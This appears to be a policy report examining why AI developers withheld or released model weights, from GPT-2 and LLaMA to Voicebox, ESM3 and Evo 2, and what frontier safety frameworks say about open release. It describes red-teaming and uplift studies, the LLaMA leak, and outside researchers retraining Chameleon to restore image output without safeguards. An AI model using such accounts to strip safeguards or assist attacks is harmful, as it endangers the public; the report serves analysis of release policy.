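The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of the complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle the question of motive.

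### Did OpenAI set its criterion in advance?

OpenAI can cite the 2016 email and the 2018 Charter as evidence that it planned to become less open long before it had anything to sell. But these documents would count as a criterion set in advance only if they also specified when a model's weights should stay private.

| Date | Statement | Audience | Reason for being less open | When this would start or end |
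|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founding announcement | Public and recruits | Safety, in a single word | Not stated |
| January 2016 | Sutskever's email | Three colleagues | Safety | Starts as AI gets "closer" |
| April 2018 | Charter | Public | Safety and security | Starts "in the future" |
| June 2020 | API announcement | Developers and customers | Revenue, running costs, misuse | No end stated |
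| March 2023 | GPT-4 report | Researchers and public | Competition and safety | No end stated |

Because the email was private, nobody outside a small circle could have held OpenAI to it until 2024, four years after the GPT-3 decision. It also didn't specify how close to "building AI" was close enough.

OpenAI published its Charter before GPT-3, but the Charter also doesn't specify when OpenAI would start publishing less. It only forecasts that this would happen at some point, so OpenAI could have published GPT-3 or withheld it without contradicting the Charter. The Charter is more specific about competition. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

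The Charter also predicted that OpenAI would publish less, and gave only safety and security as reasons. It did not give revenue, which OpenAI listed first in 2020, or competition, which Sutskever put first in 2023. The early documents are good evidence that the founders took the safety argument seriously before they had a product. But these documents contain no release criterion, so they do not change the label for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

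### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic's leaders had been at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release. Anthropic kept its commercial models closed from the start, so it never went through a change of policy like OpenAI's. It began offering Claude to the public in March 2023 through an API and a chat service.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It had also trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, deploying Claude only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. This resembles a marginal test, but Anthropic applied it to offering the model as a service and did not suggest that it would publish Claude's weights once similar weights were available elsewhere.

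In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a US Senate subcommittee a reason that does apply to weights: developers lose control of a model once they release it. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument for its API in 2020. On this evidence, Anthropic gave its reason for withholding the first Claude models after it had withheld them.

Amodei's argument applies to weak models as well as strong ones. To make it a criterion, Anthropic would have had to say how much potential harm makes the loss of control unacceptable. Neither the essay nor the testimony gave such a threshold or any other condition for publishing Claude. Neither gave revenue as a reason for keeping the weights private, although Anthropic was selling access to the model. Anthropic's policy statement on open weights dates from 2026, too late to have set a criterion for the early Claude models.

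## How did Meta decide on the Llama models?

Unlike OpenAI, Meta, the owner of Facebook, became more open with its model weights over time. In 2022 it gave approved researchers the weights of a model the size of GPT-3, and from July 2023 it let almost anyone download its main language models and build products with them. During these years it also held back one model because it had not been tested enough, kept some out of Europe for legal reasons, and did not release the largest, apparently because it was not good enough.

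| Release | Who could get the weights | Licence | Meta's main reason for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (May 2022) | Approved researchers (smaller versions: anyone) | Non-commercial | Outsiders could study a large model |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Approved researchers | Non-commercial | Researchers without much computing power could take part |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Anyone who accepted the terms | Commercial, with limits for the largest companies | Innovation, and safety through outside scrutiny |
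| Llama 3 to 3.3 (2024) | The same, but no image-reading versions for the EU | Much the same | Wider access and less concentrated power |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Anyone outside the EU who accepted the terms | Much the same | Openness helps developers, Meta and the world |

### Research access and the leak

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 so that outsiders could study a model of that kind. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) said the company had chosen a non-commercial licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They had found that the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and they wanted researchers to measure such problems before companies used it. They did not say what result would make it ready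 for commercial use, or why people needed approval for the version with 175 billion parameters but not for the one with 66 billion. By late July 2022, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for access and approved 668 organisations (Meta, 2022).

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. This time people needed approval to get the weights for any size. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) repeats the earlier sentence about misuse and adds that the company would decide on access case by case. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

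Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the Llama leak as the first public leak of a major technology company's private model. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but told Vice that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta also said it would keep sharing its research.

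US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley thought Meta should have foreseen the leak. Meta had already given OPT-175B to hundreds of organisations on similar terms without a comparable leak, but few people could have used a stolen copy, because Meta's code needed 16 data-centre processors to run it. The smaller LLaMA models needed much less hardware, so more people had a reason to want the weights and pass them on. 4chan users were soon claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines.

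In a letter dated 6 June 2023, the senators asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether Meta had a policy on when a model should not be available to the public (U.S. Senate, 2023). They suggested that the policy could depend on how capable the model was at particular tasks or how many parameters it had. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Meta's announcement of Llama 2, six weeks after the letter, contained no such policy.

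### Llama 2 and the missing version

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each came as a base model, which continues text, and as a chat model that Meta had trained to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Companies could use both for free, but any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Companies that passed the limit later did not need this permission. The licence also barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to improve other companies' language models. Fortune (2023) noted the contrast between the user limit and Meta's altruistic tone.

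Meta reversed its safety argument in less than five months. In February it restricted access to LLaMA to prevent misuse. In July, Meta (2023) wrote that openness was safer, because thousands of outsiders could find faults and help fix them. It did not explain why this had not applied to LLaMA. The chat models' safety training would not fully explain the change, because Meta also released the base models, which had none. The leak is a better explanation, since anyone who wanted LLaMA could already get it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the largest Llama 2 base model scored 68.9%, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. Releasing Llama 2 probably added little risk, but Meta did not make that argument in its announcement.

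Before Llama 2's release, more than 350 people tried to make the models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests of whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons turned up only "marginal" findings and that Meta mitigated them, but it gives no scores for these tests.

Meta had also trained a version with 34 billion parameters, but held back both its base and chat models because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". This is the clearest case of Meta withholding a Llama model on safety grounds, though the reason was missing tests rather than a bad result. In the results that Touvron and colleagues published, the 34-billion-parameter models don't stand out as dangerous. Human raters judged that the chat model broke Meta's safety rules in 4.45% of its answers to about 2,000 hostile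 prompts, compared with 3.88% for Falcon, an open-weight model already available, although Falcon's very short answers left less room for violations. The 34-billion-parameter base model also produced less toxic text than the larger one that Meta released.

The delay seems to have prevented little harm, since anyone could download a more capable model with twice as many parameters on the same day. Meta may have been following a sensible rule against releasing untested models, however small the added risk. But it first stated that rule when it applied it, so the reason was *given at the decision*. Meta also never defined "sufficiently".

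Touvron and colleagues counted how many prompts each expert found per hour that made a model break the rules. For the smallest chat model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta could have set a maximum rate and released each model once its rate fell below that.

Meta never released the delayed model, which Epoch AI's *Llama 2-34B* still lists as closed. But in August 2023 it published *Code Llama* (2023), a set of programming models built from Llama 2, including one with 34 billion parameters. Anyone could then download and retrain a close relative of the withheld model. Meta did not say whether it had done the missing tests by then or had stopped thinking them essential.

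### The tests of Llama 3.1

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first open model at the frontier. With it, Meta published much more detailed risk tests than before. Two of them measured uplift, the extra ability the model gives someone to cause harm.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one test of whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical or biological attacks. Teams of two, whose members had either no scientific training or a moderate amount, spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web and run code. Experts scored the plans, and the teams with Llama did not do significantly better. Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of contributing to such attacks.

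In the second test, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked 62 Meta employees, some of them security experts, to hack into a simulated network. Each spent an hour using only the internet, then another hour on a similar challenge using Llama as well. Llama made no statistically significant difference to how much they completed, though novices seemed to benefit slightly. Results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but not against a modest one.

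The researchers also tested what the model could do by itself:

- In 250 simulated conversations, Llama tried to trick a victim, played by another AI model, into compromising their own security. Human raters gave a sample of its attempts 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.
- In a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows computer, it failed to exploit weaknesses effectively or to keep its access.
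- On small programs with deliberate security flaws, it did 23% better than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting them, and better than every other model tested.

Wan and colleagues concluded that the risks were comparable to those of other leading models, both open and closed. The comparison with closed models does little to justify publishing weights, because OpenAI could still restrict access to GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also recommended that hosting companies monitor how customers use Llama and run Meta's filters around it, but neither measure would stop an attacker with a private copy.

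For the phishing test, Meta used a version of the model without safety training, so refusals could not hide what it could do. The researchers did not retrain the model to make it better at attacks, though a well-funded attacker might. Retraining a model this large would have been expensive in 2024, so the omission mattered less than it would for a small model.

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) criticised the release three days later. The Center, a campaign group, wanted a law requiring developers to get a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the group's proposal would have required only registration and basic tests. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can tell in advance whether its model will exceed such a threshold.

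Meta had set no threshold of any kind for withholding Llama 3.1, and it did not say how much uplift would have stopped the release. Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting flawed programs. Wan and colleagues called that result "incremental progress", which seems reasonable given how small the test programs were. But nobody outside Meta could tell whether a lead of 50% would have changed the decision.

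### What Zuckerberg said about stopping in 2024

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 18 April 2024, Zuckerberg said he was strongly inclined towards open release but had not committed to publishing everything. He said Meta would not publish a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg answered that any product can behave badly, and that what mattered was whether Meta could mitigate the behaviour.

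Zuckerberg made this remark three months before Llama 3.1 405B was released, so it can count as a criterion set in advance. But he named no capability or test, and he left the judgement to Meta's feeling at the time. Mitigation is also a difficult standard for open weights, because others can train refusals away. Read strictly, his answer would rule out publishing any model that is safe only because it refuses. Meta evidently did not read it that way, since it relied partly on safety training for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

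Zuckerberg's open letter of 23 July 2024 accompanied Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) summarised the letter as explaining why open source is good for developers, Meta and the world. Zuckerberg argued that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model. He added that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", so Meta lost little by giving its own away.

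Zuckerberg gave no condition for stopping in his letter, but he did propose a way to measure harm. He wrote that the starting point should be whether a model helps people do more harm than they could using information they can quickly find through a search engine. Both uplift studies used this comparison. A search engine is a better baseline than the previous open-weight model because search engines improve slowly, so the comparison would still detect risk that builds up over several releases. Zuckerberg did not say how much additional harm would be too much, which Meta would need to know to use the comparison as a criterion for stopping.

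Neither statement bound Meta to much. In April Zuckerberg reserved the right to stop, and in July he explained why Meta had not.

### Europe and the image-reading models

When Meta released Llama 3.1, it was also developing versions that could interpret images and video. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these as "not yet ready for release". The delay was due to quality and was temporary. In September 2024, Meta published Llama 3.2, which included two models that could interpret images.

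The usage policy for Llama 3.2 gave no rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta had told the news site Axios in July that it would keep such models out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios, Meta's main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' data. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the multimodal models, and the text-only models remained available. For companies elsewhere, Meta kept the limit of 700 million users.

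The European restriction fits a concern about Meta's own legal exposure, because it deterred law-abiding companies and universities. Safety cannot explain it, since anyone in Europe willing to ignore the licence could still obtain a copy. Meta specified which models the restriction covered and who could not use them, which was more precise than anything it said about danger. The restriction applied to the whole Llama 4 family, because all of those models handle images.

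### Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that it also previewed a third, Behemoth. Behemoth was the teacher model, meaning Meta had used its output to train the smaller ones. With about 2 trillion parameters, it was roughly five times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta said it was still training Behemoth and did not promise a release date for its weights.

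In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth from early summer to autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some staff doubted that its advantage over earlier models justified releasing it. In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of disappointing internal results, and that leaders of its new Superintelligence Labs had discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, but both gave the model's performance as the reason for the delay.

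Meta also had a reputation to protect. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to tests used to compare models, according to *Life After Llama*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Another disappointing release would have damaged Meta's reputation further.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a statement about "superintelligence", by which he meant AI that surpasses people. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta would keep sharing leading models. But he added that some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, and that publishing those might mainly help competitors.

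AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) called this a "dramatic pivot" and discussed it together with Behemoth's delay. Zuckerberg's emphasis had changed. A year earlier he had presented openness as serving Meta's interests, and now he was asking whether it helped Meta's rivals. But in April 2024 he had reserved the right to withhold models, so he broke no promise. He also did not attribute Behemoth's delay to danger, which would have been an unlikely reason because its developers reportedly found the model too weak.

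Like the April 2024 remark, the July 2025 statement gave no measurable test for when to stop releasing weights. Zuckerberg did not tie "careful" to any test result or say how anyone would recognise superintelligence. By then Meta had promised in its safety framework to stop developing any model whose critical risks it could not mitigate, but Zuckerberg did not connect his statement to the framework's thresholds.

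Meta never announced a reason for leaving Behemoth unpublished, so its criterion was *not given*. The company released no new model for the next year, then released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026.

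## Which speech, image and biology models were held back, and why?

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that generates speech, but kept its weights private. A month later, the company opened Llama 2 to the public. A developer can hardly list all the kinds of harm a language model can help with, but the main danger of a speech model is that someone can use it to imitate a real person's voice. Image models can produce fake or sexual pictures of real people, and some biology models might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin.

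A developer that can identify the specific harm a model could do can remove the function responsible, leave the relevant data out of training, or give the weights only to certain people, instead of publishing everything or nothing.

| Model | What the developer held back | Reason it gave | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (Google, 2022) | Code and public access | Flawed training data, risks of unrestricted access | At announcement |
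| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, 2022) | Nothing | None needed | No limit |
| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | Weights and code | "Potential risks of misuse" | At announcement |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | All public access | Research project, with impersonation named as a risk | At announcement |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Weights, at first from everyone and later from non-academics | Commercial interests | At announcement |
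| Chameleon (Meta, 2024) | Image output | "Risks remain" | At release |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Larger versions, and data on viruses and toxins | Misuse | Before training, for the data |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | Data on some viruses | Misuse | Before training |
| VibeVoice (Microsoft, 2025) | Code, then the means to add new voices | Actual misuse, then deepfakes | After the first release |

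### Voicebox and VALL-E

Voicebox could match a style of speech from a two-second recording, according to Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). In a more technical post, Meta said it was not releasing the model or code "at this time" because of the risk of misuse, but did not say what kind. The Independent noticed the omission and suggested possibilities such as scam calls in a copied voice.

Meta withheld Voicebox even though it had built a classifier that it called highly effective at telling the model's output from real speech. OpenAI, by contrast, released the largest GPT-2 with a detector it considered too weak to work alone. Meta did not say how accurate a detector would have to be to change its decision. Even a perfect detector would do little for someone who gets a phone call from a scammer imitating a relative's voice to ask for money.

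When Meta released Llama 2 the following month, it argued that openness made a model safer because outsiders could find its faults. It didn't explain why this did not apply to Voicebox. One good reason is that the risk came from Voicebox imitating voices convincingly, as it was built to do, so finding faults would not remove that risk.

Microsoft had described a similar model, VALL-E, in January 2023, which needed a three-second recording to imitate a voice. Its researchers tested VALL-E on 40 speakers who were not in its training data, and listeners rated how much each clip sounded like the speaker. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) reports average scores of 4.38 for VALL-E, 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for an earlier system. The researchers warned that people might use the model to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate someone,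 and suggested building a detector for the speech it generates.

Its successor, VALL-E 2, matched or beat real recordings on two standard test sets. *VALL-E 2* (2024) calls the model "purely a research project" and says Microsoft has no plans to put it in a product or widen access. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page carries the same statement and adds that a version used with new speakers in the real world should include a detector for synthetic speech and a way to make sure the speaker approves.

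Microsoft's two conditions are more specific than anything Meta offered for Voicebox, but they suit a paid service better than a download, because a company can check for consent only while it runs the model itself. Read literally, the consent condition would keep the weights private whatever the test results. Microsoft mentioned the risk of impersonation alongside its lack of plans to release VALL-E 2, but did not explicitly say that the risk was the reason.

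### VibeVoice

Microsoft, by contrast, published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) warned that people could use such speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and advised against commercial use without more testing.

Eleven days later Microsoft shut down the project's code page. Microsoft wrote in its *VibeVoice* (2025) project log that it had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. It had foreseen misuse before publishing the model, but withdrew it only after finding actual misuse, when anyone could already have made a copy.

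In an earlier version of the log, which survives in an outside copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition for a model that people run on their own machines. Microsoft later dropped the condition and wrote instead that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

The withdrawal was also partial. The weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version were still on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page in August 2026. The largest version no longer appears in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection, but other people have put copies online.

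In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime, without the component needed to imitate new voices, which converts a recording into numbers the model can use. The model speaks in voices Microsoft has prepared, and users who want a custom voice have to ask the company. Microsoft also added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to the audio.

By late 2025, publishing Voicebox or VALL-E 2 would probably have added much less risk than when their developers first withheld them. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* documentation reports results from a standard test in which software scored how closely each system's output matched the original speaker. VibeVoice-Realtime scored 0.695, compared with 0.662 for Voicebox and 0.643 for VALL-E 2. That score overstates what the public release can do, because the release lacks the component needed to copy a new speaker. But on another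 test, two systems with open weights, MaskGCT and CosyVoice 2, scored higher than VibeVoice-Realtime.

Microsoft did release the weights of VibeVoice-ASR, which turns speech into text, in January 2026, although the model is several times larger than the two speech generators the company still offered. In Solaiman's survey of language models, larger models tended to be closed. Here the model's function mattered more than its size, as one would expect if the worry was impersonation.

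### Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Chameleon

In May 2022, Google announced Imagen, a model that generates images from written descriptions. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), its researchers said they would not release the code or a public demo. One reason was that the model could reproduce harmful associations about marginalised groups from its training data, which came partly from the web. They said they would look for a way to open the model that balanced outside auditing against "the risks of unrestricted open-access", but gave no criteria for deciding when to do so.

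Three months later the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model of the same kind. It went first to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the model caused an ethical controversy before its public release because it lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. Willison dates the public release to 22 August and saw a crucial difference from DALL-E in that Stability AI had "released the whole thing".

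Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion listed forbidden uses, and the software included a filter for unwanted images. But the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust the filter and that they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many people could run it at home, unmonitored.

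Google and Stability AI largely agreed about what image generators could do, but disagreed about who should be responsible for the problems they could cause. Google thought the developer had to solve those problems before release, while Stability AI left much of that duty to the user. Measuring the model would not have settled this disagreement, which may be why neither company proposed a measurement. The release of Stable Diffusion also weakened the case for withholding other image generators of similar quality, since people could already use a comparable model.

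Meta held back the image generator of Chameleon, a family of models that could take in and produce both text and images. On 18 June 2024, Meta (2024) released two versions, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, that could take in images but produce only text, under a research-only licence. Meta said that it had trained the models for safety but that "risks remain", and that it was not releasing the image generator "at this time". It did not say which risks remained, or what would have to change before it released the generator.

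Meta's restriction on Chameleon's image output lasted only weeks. Because Meta had trained the model on images and text together, the published weights still contained much of what it had learned about making images. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su et al., 2024), published in July, describes restoring image output to the smaller version with a modest amount of extra training. The researchers acknowledged that they had not trained their version to avoid harmful images. Meta's decision therefore left the public with an image generator that had fewer safeguards than Meta might have given it.

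VibeVoice-Realtime should be harder to restore than Chameleon, because Microsoft left out an entire component and someone would have to supply a working replacement. Meta had switched off an ability that Chameleon's weights still largely contained.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, announced it in May 2024. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work. The company said this balanced access for research with protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress.

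Biologists objected that they could not reproduce the published AlphaFold 3 results without the code or weights. Google DeepMind soon promised to release a version within six months, and did so in November. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* describes the release, which is more restricted than "open source" suggests. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics can get the weights, and they have to request them.

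Google DeepMind says on its *AlphaFold 3* request form that it will reply within two or three working days. It grants access at its "sole discretion" and allows people to use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. That last term makes it unlawful to use a leaked copy, but it cannot prevent a leak like LLaMA's.

A licence that restricts weights to academics protects a business better than it protects the public. A drug company is unlikely to build a product on weights it has no right to use, since it could lose the product in court, but someone planning a crime would not care about the licence. The restriction therefore fits the commercial motive that Google DeepMind openly stated, and it would have been a weak safeguard against biological weapons. The company changed its policy when scientists complained, without any new finding about what the model could do.

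### Data left out before training

Developers of two other biology models cited misuse and acted on it earlier. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced ESM3, a model that generates proteins. The company trained ESM3 in three sizes but published only the weights of the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, for non-commercial use. Before training that version, it removed viral proteins from the training data, along with proteins from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The open model still did well on general tests of protein structure, but poorly on tests involving viral proteins.

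Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published the weights of Evo 2 in February 2025. Its developers trained the model on DNA from all branches of life but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They found that it performed poorly on those viruses and well elsewhere, as they had intended. The omission also makes the model less useful to researchers who work on vaccines and treatments. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so leaving out the data makes it harder to use Evo 2 on these viruses but does not prevent it.

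Image developers have also started to limit what their models can produce before releasing the weights. Black Forest Labs (2026), a German company that publishes the weights of some of its image models, filters pornography and known images of child sexual abuse out of its training data. Because a model can still combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture, the company also trains its models further, after the main training, to suppress certain concepts. According to documentation hosted by NVIDIA, outside evaluators tested versions of FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the downloadable models, before its release.

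Filtering the initial training data is the only limit described here that had to come before training. That makes the stated reason easier to believe, because a developer choosing its data does not yet know how good the model will be or what rivals will have published by the time it is finished. Filtering is also hard to reverse. Meta could have published Chameleon's image generator later, but Arc Institute would have to retrain Evo 2, at least in part, to undo its filtering.

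EvolutionaryScale decided on its filter early, however, but told the public about it only when it released the model, so as far as outsiders could tell, its criterion was *given at the decision*. Arc Institute has a better claim to have set its rule in advance, because the first Evo model's developers had already described leaving out the same kinds of virus in 2024. The filter also explains only part of how ESM3 was released. EvolutionaryScale offered the larger versions through its own paid service, and keeping those weights private protected its income as well as the public.

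## What do published safety frameworks say about releasing weights?

Arc Institute's rule about viruses covered one family of models, but several larger developers have published general rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, for all of their most capable models. In each framework, the developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, sets risk thresholds, and describes what it will do when a model reaches one.

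METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to adopt them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve was Chinese, so the list omits open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

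METR grouped the contents of the frameworks under nine headings. One is the security of model weights, meaning protection from theft, but none covers a developer's own choice to publish them.

### Nine frameworks compared

Four developers' current safety frameworks vary considerably in how they treat open weights: Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

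| Developer and version | Does it address open weights? | Is there a level at which weights must stay private? | Are the thresholds numerical? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Yes, in the rules for testing | No, but dangerous models need adequate safeguards | Partly, through examples | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes, in the rules for testing and review | No, but dangerous models need adequate safeguards | Only for AI that improves AI | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
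| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes, as an exception to its security rules | No | No | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No, only theft | No | Only for AI that improves AI | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

METR recorded what five other developers had committed to by December 2025:

| Developer | Does it set capability thresholds? | Does it state when it would halt a deployment? | Does it commit to drawing out a model's full ability in tests? |
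|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, in words | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, in words | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, with numbers | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

The last column matters most for a developer that publishes weights, because outsiders can spend as long as they like drawing out abilities that a quick test missed. xAI doesn't firmly commit to its numerical thresholds, describing them as ones it "may utilize". Microsoft chose to define its thresholds in words rather than numbers for flexibility. Cohere concentrates on everyday harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, so it has less need for a threshold for catastrophe.

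### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI asks its testers to approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model. If it plans to release the weights, this testing includes retraining the model, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. Releasing the weights of a model that OpenAI already offers as a service can also trigger a new review if the earlier reports on the model's abilities and safeguards no longer apply.

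A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its safeguards against malicious users are robust refusals, monitoring, and limiting access to people it trusts. OpenAI could not rely on any of these once the weights were public, so it is hard to see how a High model could qualify for open release, though OpenAI has not ruled it out.

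OpenAI would also no longer withhold GPT-2 under this framework. In 2019, it mainly feared that people would use the model to deceive others. In 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, an additional document written to meet new legal requirements. In it, OpenAI promises to fit its safeguards to how it releases a model, but sets no threshold for publishing weights. OpenAI also lists manipulation as a risk again, and suggests that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. Models with published weights would lack that monitoring.

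Google DeepMind treats open release as an exception to its security rules. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, for example by being able to help attackers with modest resources cause severe harm with biological weapons, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. It must normally also protect the weights to a recommended standard, but may waive that standard if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

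The remaining risk must still be acceptable. Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let others remove any safeguard, but it also considers what other publicly available models can do. If a rival had released an equally capable and poorly protected model, Google could conclude that its own release would add little risk.

The exception has no upper limit, so on paper it covers even a model that could automate the work of any AI research team at Google. The company recommends its strictest security for such a model because unrestricted access could be catastrophic. Google would be unlikely to publish those weights, but it has not named a point at which it would have to keep weights private.

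Anthropic's framework discusses the theft of weights but not their release. Its first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights will make small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that had published the weights would struggle to make this argument, because small groups could get them without stealing them.

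Anthropic's reasoning elsewhere supports the same conclusion. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said the danger at a similar threshold came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, than from theft. Publishing the weights would directly allow such use. However, Anthropic has not turned this reasoning into a rule, and it has not said whether it could publish a model below the threshold.

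### Which comparison counts

Some labs measure the risk a model adds against a fixed baseline, which keeps risk from building up unnoticed over successive releases. OpenAI asks how much its model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Version 2 of Meta's framework covers only catastrophes that people could not currently cause without general-purpose AI. Version 1.1 referred to all "existing tools and resources", which could include a rival's model.

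Labs may also consider marginal risk when deciding whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would be hard to meet if both companies published their weights. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

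Meta does not apply its fixed baseline consistently. The company defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Such a study measures only marginal risk, so it could show almost no uplift from a new model even if earlier ones had already made a dangerous task much easier.

### What Meta changed in 2026

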